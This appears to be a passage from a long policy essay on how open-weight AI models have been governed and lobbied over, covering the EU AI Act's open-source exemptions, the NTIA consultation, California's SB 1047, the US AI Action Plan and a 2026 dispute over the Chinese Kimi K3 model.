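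The exemptions for general-purpose models matter more, but they do not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those about as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate allows six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

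6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24.

That is just under the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on a similar amount of text, is at nearly four times the threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a smaller model in this class if it is equally capable.

Developers of these models have to test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. They also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which they often know before training ends. The Commission can therefore hear about a model while it is still possible to prevent its release, but developers do not need the Commission's permission to publish.

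People who adapt a model rarely take on any of these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they normally do so only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For Apertus, that would mean further training on about 5 trillion tokens. A hospital training Apertus on 5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the letters, would use 15 million tokens, about 330,000 times fewer.

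### What the Commission counts as open source

The European Commission explained who qualifies for the exemptions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), after a month-long public consultation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

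To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission (2025) rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, require a separate licence for certain commercial uses, or impose extra terms on companies with many users. The developer also must not make money from access to the model, for instance by charging businesses for what academics get free or by offering it only on a website with advertisements. The developer may sell optional support.

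Llama's special terms for very large companies therefore disqualify it, and Stability AI's monthly fee for businesses would too. Qwen3 and Apertus have an Apache licence, which meets the test. BLOOM is harder to classify because one paragraph of the guidelines allows almost no restrictions on use, while another accepts proportionate ones that protect safety or fundamental rights. BLOOM's ban on fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights might pass, but its ban on all medical advice seems too broad.

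The developer does not have to publish the training code or the data. The Act's version of open source is therefore close to the G7's "Open Weights AI" and falls well short of the Open Source Initiative's definition. According to the guidelines, published weights and instructions already make a model fairly transparent, so the Act drops some of the paperwork, but they reveal little about the training data or copyright, so the duties on those two subjects remain.

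### How the exemptions entered the law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal mainly regulated particular uses of AI and had no special rules for general-purpose models or open source. In 2022 the member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, moved to extend the rules to general-purpose systems. In August of that year, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warned that this would burden open-source developers and leave AI development to large technology companies.

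In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own position, which exempted most open-source components but not foundation models. Developers of foundation models would have the same duties whether or not they released them openly. The next month GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future published a joint paper. They asked for the final law to state clearly that developers could share components in public repositories without taking on the Act's duties. They also asked for proportionate rules on foundation models that took account of open development.

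They got part of what they wanted. An explanatory passage in the final Act says that publishing a component in an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it, and Article 53(2) exempts open models from the two documentation duties. But Parliament had written similar language about repositories before the joint paper appeared, so the paper can at most have helped preserve it. Earlier lobbying, such as LAION's open letter to Parliament in April, may have helped produce that language.

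The exemption for models is better evidence of influence, because Parliament refused one in June but the final law contains one. This doesn't prove that the coalition was responsible, because by November three of the EU's largest governments were arguing for much lighter rules on all foundation models, open or closed.

### Mistral and the three governments

In a joint paper that month, France, Germany and Italy opposed what they called "un-tested norms" for foundation models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, with no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks come from how people use AI, not from the technology itself, and that Europe needed rules under which its own companies could compete.

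Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that April, held much the same view. It had released its first model under an Apache licence in September. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said publicly that the Act should regulate products according to their risk and should not regulate the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company and owned shares in it. In June he had helped organise a letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's version would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

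O and Mensch both sat on the committee on generative AI that the French government set up in September 2023, so their access is well documented. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the Act, said in November that Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest. The claim that Mistral's lobbying caused France to take its position is an inference. President Emmanuel Macron's government already wanted a strong French AI industry, and may have listened to Mistral because the company shared its aims. Germany also had a national company to protect, Aleph Alpha, which opposed the same rules. Unlike Mistral, which was known for publishing weights, Aleph Alpha mostly sold access to closed models.

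Negotiators for Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December 2023 after about three days of talks. Parliament secured binding duties for every general-purpose model and stricter ones for the most capable. The governments kept those duties lighter than Parliament had wanted, with the details left to a code of practice. Macron complained days later that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer invent. All member states, including France, still approved the text in February 2024.

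Later that month, Mistral launched its most capable model, Mistral Large, as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was also investing in the company. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the law in Parliament, said lawmakers had been misled by talk of protecting European champions. The open-source exemption did not cover Mistral Large, so Mistral's general campaign against regulating models was more useful to its main product than the exemption was.

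### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. The Commission checks whether companies that sign the Code follow it. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission presented this as an inclusive process, but Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, reported in April 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. According to the two groups, civil society groups mostly attended very large meetings where they could do little more than submit questions and vote for other people's.

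The companies were dissatisfied with the outcome. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Organisations representing authors and performers complained that it did too little to protect their work. Complaints from all sides do not show who had more influence. The separate workshops are better evidence, and they suggest that developers had easier access, but not that they got the text they wanted.

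Osborne, writing for the Linux Foundation's European branch, credits open-source advocates with one modest success, a change to the third draft that let developers state on the documentation form that they had no acceptable use policy. The final Code also acknowledges that developers cannot easily monitor a model after publishing its weights. As Özcan and colleagues explain, it emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

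Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, as PPC Land reported. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August, had 26 companies, including Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. The developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek had therefore not signed. Mistral signed although a few weeks earlier it had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in applying important parts of the Act.

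### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise their developers until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, including Qwen3 and most versions of Llama.

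The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers. Some concerned safety and others copyright and training data summaries, particularly where a developer had stayed out of voluntary talks or published no summary. The copyright and summary duties also apply to developers that release their models openly.

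On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall cannot retrieve the copies people have made of published weights, so for open models the power to evaluate before release is much more useful than the power to recall.

Regnier was answering a question about security incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and what the companies have changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act in full. Its signatories, including civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament, point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU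 to be able to check those declarations. Whether the developer of an open model keeps its exemption can also depend on its own figure for training computation.

The amendments known as the AI omnibus changed other parts of the Act but left the exemption for open models as it was, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an official text that marks amended passages. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, so the bank's loan applicants will have to wait until then for most of their protection. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Act's bans cover open-source systems too, so regulators can use this one against the adapted image models that concerned Kapoor and colleagues.

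People who do not build AI now have a few formal ways to be heard. Anyone can file a complaint with the AI Office about a suspected breach, 高 explains, and whistleblowers have a separate confidential channel. In November 2026 the Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, elected one co-chair to represent each. The Commission is taking public comments until January on the form that some users of high-risk systems will have to fill in to assess effects on people's rights. None of these depends on a model being open. They may be less useful to a company that builds on an exempt open model, since it cannot complain about the lack of documentation that the developer never had to write.

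### Whether open release gave developers a stronger voice

Open release probably gave some developers a stronger voice in the debate over the AI Act. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and LAION could speak for open-source AI because they had hosted models, built them or supplied their data. They took part in the debate alongside far richer companies, and the final law included an exemption of the kind they had asked for. If all the important models had been closed in 2023, lawmakers would have had less to exempt and fewer organisations to hear from.

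But releasing models openly was not what gave the other companies their influence. Mistral had been publishing weights for only two months when the three governments issued their paper, and the arguments for protecting it were about European industry. Aleph Alpha supported the same position without a comparable record of open releases. Meta had done more than any other Western company to popularise open-weight models, yet it failed to get a Code it was willing to sign. The Commission later gave restrictions much like those in Llama's licence as examples of what does not count as open source.

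The open-source organisations won relief from paperwork for models below the systemic-risk threshold, but not for the most capable models, whose release would affect the most people. This relief benefits developers. The millions of people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion or Llama by then were not represented in the negotiations as users, and European voters were represented only by the governments and members of Parliament they had elected.

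### Whether the exemption rewards false openness

For *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University in the Netherlands compared more than 40 text and image generators on 14 points, including the training data, code, documentation and licence. For many models advertised as open, the developers had published little more than the weights. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call this "open-washing" and argue that the Act encourages it by giving open-source models special treatment without requiring openness on most of these points. They warn that if qualifying depends on the licence, companies will focus their lobbying on which terms it must include. They would prefer regulators to judge each part of a release separately.

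The Commission's guidelines, published a year later, clarify some of this. A company cannot get the exemption merely by calling its model open, and Llama, the most familiar example, does not qualify. RedMonk's count of 68 prominent models gives a rough idea of the effect. Most of the 20 with restricted licences would fail the Commission's test. The 20 with open weights would pass on licence terms, but some are probably large enough to lose the exemption anyway.

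However, none of those 20 met the G7's standard for open source, and on this point Liesenfeld and Dingemanse are still right. A developer that publishes its weights under an Apache licence and says nothing about how it trained the model gets the same exemption as the Apertus team, which published almost everything. The exemption also removes the duty to document training and testing for regulators, information that the weights alone don't provide. That documentation would have been little extra work for the Apertus team, so the exemption saves the most work for developers who disclose the least.

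The exemption is still a fairly small reward. It spares developers two sets of documents and, for foreign companies, the cost of a representative, and it no longer applies once a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. A large company seems unlikely to give away its weights for that alone. The exemption is more likely to affect what companies disclose once they have decided to publish, because it gives them no reason to release more than the weights and a usage guide. The main safeguard against this is the public summary of training data, because every developer has to write one. The summary was also among the first things the AI Office asked about.

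## The United States in 2024 and 2025: a consultation, a vetoed bill and a new federal policy

In 2024 the United States had no equivalent of the AI Act, and Congress had passed no law on publishing model weights. President Joe Biden had left the matter open in his October 2023 executive order on AI and told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, to consult the public and recommend what to do.

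### Who answered NTIA's questions

NTIA gave people about a month, until 27 March 2024, to answer 52 questions. *NTIA solicits comments on open weight AI models* summarises the subjects: degrees of openness, how the benefits and risks compare with those of closed models, the effects on competition, security and equity, and whether the government should support or restrict the release of weights.

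NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) removed duplicates and found 326. Of these, 241 came from individuals, 30 from companies, 25 from think tanks and university groups, 17 from non-profits and nine from trade associations.

The 241 individuals were unrepresentative of the public. Most of those who described themselves had a direct stake, for instance as engineers, artists or teachers, and very few wrote as consumers. A third were anonymous. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, announced the consultation at one Washington policy organisation and promoted it at another. Aaronson found no other outreach, though she says there may have been some.

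Most commenters supported open models, often while listing risks. Open release may have contributed to this support, since people who build on public models have a reason to write to an agency and something to tell it.

The executive order also narrowed the subject to models with at least tens of billions of parameters. But people were already using much smaller models to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, as Thorn, a child-protection organisation, told NTIA. NTIA described the harm and pointed out that restricting large models would not stop it.

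### Which comments reached the recommendations

Aaronson complains that NTIA "barely referred" to the comments in its final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and compares the process to talking to a brick wall. This is a fair description of the main text, but the endnotes quote dozens of comments, and several of the arguments in those comments match NTIA's own.

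The most important idea was "marginal risk". NTIA decided to count a danger only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technology such as search engines, and greater than with the weights people could already download. One endnote cites 17 comments in favour of this general approach, including those from Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A joint letter that Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted also supported it, and the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* lists that letter among the Initiative's own contributions.

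| Argument | Some of those who made it | What NTIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Openness is a matter of degree | Google, Intel, the Future of Life Institute | Discussed staged releases and access for vetted researchers |
| Open models match closed ones after a delay | Stability AI, the Center for AI Policy | Proposed testing closed models as an early warning |
| The evidence does not justify restrictions | GitHub | Reached the same conclusion, for the time being |
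| The government should prepare controls in case it needs them | Johns Hopkins | Kept restriction as an option |
| The constitution protects publishing weights as speech | The Abundance Institute, Mozilla | Noted the argument and left it to the courts |

A match does not prove that a comment changed anybody's mind. Davidson was already speaking publicly about marginal risk and a "gradient of openness" six days before the deadline. Marginal risk was also the central idea of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which NTIA cites many times. Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's lead authors, also submitted a comment. Specialists probably shaped NTIA's method through a combination of papers, meetings and comments.

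The comments NTIA quotes come overwhelmingly from organisations and named experts. Many individuals wrote a paragraph in support of open source, but NTIA counted their comments in a total that it did not break down, so the brick wall is a reasonable description for them.

### Monitor now, restrict later if necessary

NTIA published its advice on 30 July 2024. It considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and actively promoting them, and chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

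An appendix gives the example of someone with a specialised master's degree who could use a language model to make a weapon from materials sold without legal restrictions. In that case, the responsible agency should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials.

NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the model, when restricting it would achieve little. It proposed watching the best closed models, because open ones would probably reach the same level later. Commenters disagreed about how long that would take. Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, about a year and a half. Stability AI thought the gap had shrunk from 28 months to eight or ten. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate.

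By those figures, the government would have had six to 18 months to notice a danger, agree on a response and find the legal power to carry it out. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks, let alone respond to them. The plan therefore made sense only if someone built that capacity, and NTIA could do no more than recommend this to a president with six months left in office.

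### What SB 1047 asked of developers

Meanwhile, California's legislature was considering a binding law. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write a safety plan, guard the weights against theft and take precautions against "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

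Three parts of the bill alarmed people who worked on open models. It required developers to be able to shut down their models, but they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. It also held developers responsible for derivatives, so a developer might be liable if a stranger removed the safety training and caused a disaster. The rules applied above a computing threshold that open models seemed likely to reach soon.

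Wiener amended all three between the spring and August, partly in answer to open-source developers.

| Subject | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Could be read to include other people's copies | Covers only training, and copies and derivatives the developer controls |
| Derivatives | No clear point at which responsibility passed to someone else | Passes to anyone who spends over $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning |
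| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar ability | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety, on penalty of perjury | Reasonable care, with no perjury clause |

The bill would not have covered any version of Llama then available, because Meta had trained the largest with less than 4 × 10^25 operations. The shutdown problem was essentially solved too.

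The clause on derivatives was harder to fix. Fine-tuning a model the size of Apertus on the hospital's old discharge letters takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, roughly one five-millionth of the amount that would shift responsibility to the hospital. If the original model were large enough for the law to cover, its developer would still have to answer for catastrophic harm from the hospital's version and from nearly everyone else's.

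Defenders of the bill replied that it required only reasonable care, covered only enormous harms, and excluded harm from information people could easily find elsewhere. This last exclusion resembles NTIA's concept of marginal risk. The disagreement is then about what reasonable care means for a developer who knows that anyone can remove the safeguards. If a model could help somebody kill thousands of people, the only careful choice might be to keep the weights private. Opponents saw this as a threat to open release, but many supporters saw keeping such weights private as the law's purpose.

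The final bill would also have created a nine-member board to approve later changes to the thresholds, with one seat for a member of the open-source community. That seat would have given the community a formal role in governing AI, which no one had gained by publishing or downloading weights.

### The lobbying and the veto

Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face jointly objected on behalf of open development, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would harm academic research. Some of California's Democrats in Congress also opposed it, including Anna Eshoo, who signed a letter in 2024 asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. She had urged the White House to consider export controls after the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022.

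The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was one of its sponsors. In July, Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, asked for changes. Wiener made many of them, including dropping a proposed new state agency, and the company then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

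Developers' positions on the bill did not always depend on whether their models were open. OpenAI and Google sold mainly closed models but opposed the bill, as Meta did. The company that did most to change the text in August had no open models. Open-source organisations won changes to the clauses that concerned them most, but they had powerful allies whose objections had little to do with openness.

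Both houses passed the bill in August by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he criticised it for regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous and that the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He made no argument about open models in the message, but less than two weeks earlier he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on the open-source community.

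It is therefore hard to say how much open-source advocates contributed to the veto. The official reason is even some evidence against their influence, since a law that covered small models according to their dangers would apply to far more open ones. Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to help the state develop its approach to AI, so at least one prominent opponent of the bill gained a direct role in later policy.

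### What the polls asked

Both sides claimed public support. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians in July 2024 and found 59% in support of the bill and 20% against. In its question, the institute described a law that would require developers of advanced AI to test for safety, and make them liable if they failed to take appropriate precautions and their models caused catastrophic harm. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against. In its question, the Chamber warned of a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and companies taking jobs out of California.

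Support exceeded opposition by 39 points in one poll and fell short by 18 in the other. The samples and dates differed, but a gap this large is probably due mostly to the wording. Supporters of the bill called the Chamber's question biased, with good reason. Under the final version, a start-up would have taken on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning one that the law already covered. Wiener had also removed the agency by then. The Institute's question was closer to the text but mentioned only the bill's benefits, and few people will defend companies that neglect precautions against catastrophe. Most respondents had probably heard little about the bill before a pollster described it.

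An earlier poll for the same Institute asked about open models, which neither of these questions mentioned. Aaronson reprints its wording. In September 2023, 1,128 people read that open-sourcing might spread AI's benefits among the masses, and that bad actors might use open models for propaganda or biological weapons. Asked whether "we" should open-source powerful AI models, 23% said yes, 47% said no and 30% did not know.

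This question presented both sides of the argument, though it defined an open model by its published code and never mentioned weights. Its result is almost the reverse of the NTIA consultation's, where most individuals favoured openness. Neither group had much information about the other's concerns, and neither result shows what an informed public would choose. But the contrast shows that it would be misleading to treat the people who answer a technical consultation as "the public".

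### DeepSeek's R1 and Washington's response

On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best on several tests. Its licence let anyone use it, alter it and train other models on its output. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

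Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 31 January that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model two months later and released gpt-oss in August. As with Baidu in China, a rival's free model seems to have pushed a company with closed models to change its release policy.

In response, Josh Hawley, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, but the bill did not become law. Several states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. Other politicians concluded that America needed strong open models of its own.

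That second conclusion was not new. In August 2024, Dahlgren (2024) had asked in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* whether Chinese open models would replace American ones if the United States withdrew from the market. He also argued that the Pentagon had its own interest in openness, because access to the weights would let it run a model on secure machines and hire a different contractor to maintain it, much as the army insists on the technical data for its helicopters. NTIA had warned that restrictions might send talent and investment abroad.

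### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a plan for AI. It later published more than 10,000 of them, about 30 times as many as NTIA had received. Many individuals objected to companies training models on copyrighted work without permission. Several technology companies and open-source organisations asked the government to support open models.

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan does not address whether developers must pay for copyrighted training material, though Trump said at the launch that they could not be expected to pay for everything a model learned from. But it gives supporters of open models much of what they wanted. It endorses these models because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data can run them privately, and researchers need them. It adds that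 open models could become global standards, and that the United States should have leading ones "founded on American values".

The plan's practical measures were modest. It proposes easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and assigns NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models. It also assigns the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models for censorship and assess the most advanced American ones for national security risks. Officials would therefore keep monitoring models, as NTIA had advised, but the plan dropped NTIA's emphasis on being ready to restrict weights. The federal government would reopen that question in 2026.

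In the plan, the federal government endorses open models but leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".

DeepSeek's release of R1 only partly explains this. The Biden administration had already moved towards openness, first in NTIA's advice and then in an export rule issued a week before the release, which controlled the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published ones. Vice-President JD Vance had argued for open-source AI as a senator, and Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, so a Trump administration would probably have rejected restrictions anyway. R1 had more effect on the reasons and urgency behind the policy, because officials who might only have tolerated open weights now saw them as a contest with China that they wanted to win.

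### What a comment, a poll and a rival's model could change

Written comments worked best when officials could use them in a document they already had to write. NTIA drew a method from the case for marginal risk, and Wiener drew better definitions from objections to SB 1047. Commenters needed lawyers or researchers to write this kind of comment, but they did not need to have released a model. The results reflected advice from both Johns Hopkins and Anthropic. The number of commenters mattered much less, as thousands of people found when they wrote to the White House about copyright.

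The polls had no visible effect on the outcome in California. They may have reassured legislators, but Newsom vetoed the bill although several showed strong support for it. Ignoring a poll doesn't hurt a politician unless voters care enough about the subject to remember it at the next election, and in 2024 they probably didn't care that much about frontier AI. The polls' results also conflicted, so each side could cite a figure in its favor.

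DeepSeek influenced the debate in Washington without having to persuade anyone there. Once its weights were public, an American ban on releases could no longer stop people from getting models of that quality, and anyone arguing for restrictions had to explain what they would still achieve. Openness mattered here, as it had not for the comments or the polls. If the weights had stayed private, a cheap Chinese chatbot would still have frightened investors, but American companies could not have built on it, and officials would have had less reason to worry about whose open models the world would adopt.

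R1 is therefore good evidence that an open release can influence policy. The influence came from DeepSeek's decision in Hangzhou to publish a strong model. Millions of Americans added to the alarm by downloading the app, but they gained no say in that decision or in their own government's response.

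## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over restricting open weights in Washington

In 2025 the Trump administration endorsed open models and left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. Kimi K3, a much stronger Chinese model, reopened the question in July 2026. Officials considered limiting what Americans could do with Chinese weights, and hundreds of companies campaigned against the idea.

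### Moonshot's release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests and was much cheaper to use. Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available. Moonshot did not publish the promised weights until 27 July, so for eleven days American officials were debating a model that people could not yet download. Moonshot could still have decided against releasing the weights during that time, but nobody in Washington had the power to force that decision.

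K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about 100 times the memory of an ordinary laptop, so most people have to use K3 through a company that hosts it. OpenRouter listed seven hosts on release day, most charging the same price as Moonshot.

Moonshot also kept some control over those hosts through K3's licence. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence with this condition would not count as open source.

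A government also has more power over a model when its users depend on hosts. An American ban could not retrieve the files, but a ban on hosting K3 would cut off most of its American users. The same ban would have very little effect on a model that runs on a laptop.

### The limits that officials considered

Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese models well before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four ideas from 2025:

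- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning about them.
- The president could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce could use its powers over supply chains against the models.

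Officials who wanted to keep regulation light stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left.

The administration was also increasingly angry about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models this way (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July Kratsios said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable and trained K3 on Nvidia servers that it was not allowed to have. Moonshot did not respond. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List.

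Kratsios nevertheless continued to defend open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration considered distillation normal when developers had permission and used it to make smaller models, but considered it theft when they used fraudulent accounts to do it on a large scale.

The New York Times reported that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks discussing what to do. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises the report, lists sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models among the options. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban. Both accounts could be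 true, because officials had options short of a blanket ban. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure might be enough to make companies give up Chinese models.

The Entity List may be a weaker tool than the debate implied. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, was already on it, but Hugging Face could still download and run the model that July. Being on the list makes it harder for a company to buy American technology, which is different from stopping Americans from using weights the company has already released.

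The security case against K3 itself was also mixed. On 23 July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint evaluation that found K3 significantly worse than other leading models at carrying out cyberattacks. Under the marginal-risk standard NTIA adopted in 2024, this was a reason not to single K3 out. The finding did not address the complaints about distillation or the worry that American businesses would come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

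### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, 25 organisations published an open letter to policymakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first ever post on X. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text with its original signatories:

- Large technology companies: Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Dell.
- Developers of AI models: Mistral, Reflection, Black Forest Labs and Arcee AI.
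- Investors: Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and Emergence Capital.
- Non-profits and associations: Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the American Innovators Network.
- Other companies: Hugging Face, Palantir, CrowdStrike, Replit, Perplexity, ServiceNow, Box, Telnyx, Arena and Mariana Minerals.

They argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Competition among developers, hosts and applications would then lower costs and spread the benefits. Customers could keep control of their data and avoid being tied to one supplier, much as the hospital did.

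The signatories admitted that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, arguing that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. They also said that outside researchers can find flaws in open models and develop safeguards, whereas relying on a few closed models concentrates the risk of failure. They asked the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". On distillation, they wanted the law to target unlawful copying, not the technique, a position close to the administration's.

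Their case for customer control is good, but the comparison with open-source software is weaker on safety. Users of ordinary software want flaws repaired and usually install the fix, but if a published model is found to help attackers, the attackers have good reason to keep the old version.

The letter does not mention China. According to an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such, and officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which happened to be open. The signatories were therefore opposing a broader measure than the ones under discussion, which probably made the letter easier to sign. An American developer of open models, such as Reflection or Arcee AI, might benefit if the government restricted only its Chinese competitors, but would suffer if it restricted all open weights.

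### How many signed and what they stood to gain

The number of signatories grew quickly, so reports give different totals. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave a total of 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gave more than 270 on 3 August, by which time Amazon and SpaceX had signed. Nvidia launched a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July, and it later grew to more than 230 members.

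Most of the signatories had a fairly obvious commercial reason to support open weights.

| Group | Examples | What open weights offered them |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware makers | Nvidia, Dell | More organisations running their own models and buying equipment |
| Cloud companies | Microsoft, later Amazon and Google | Models to host and charge for without training them |
| Companies building on others' models | Replit, Perplexity | Lower costs and a better bargaining position |
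| Developers of open models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to keep publishing |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Start-ups that need less money |
| Open-source organisations and hosts | Linux Foundation, Hugging Face | More models for their communities to use |

Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said openly in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone in the business would welcome it. Forlini adds that Nvidia might come to rely on customers who run open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to depend less on its chips.

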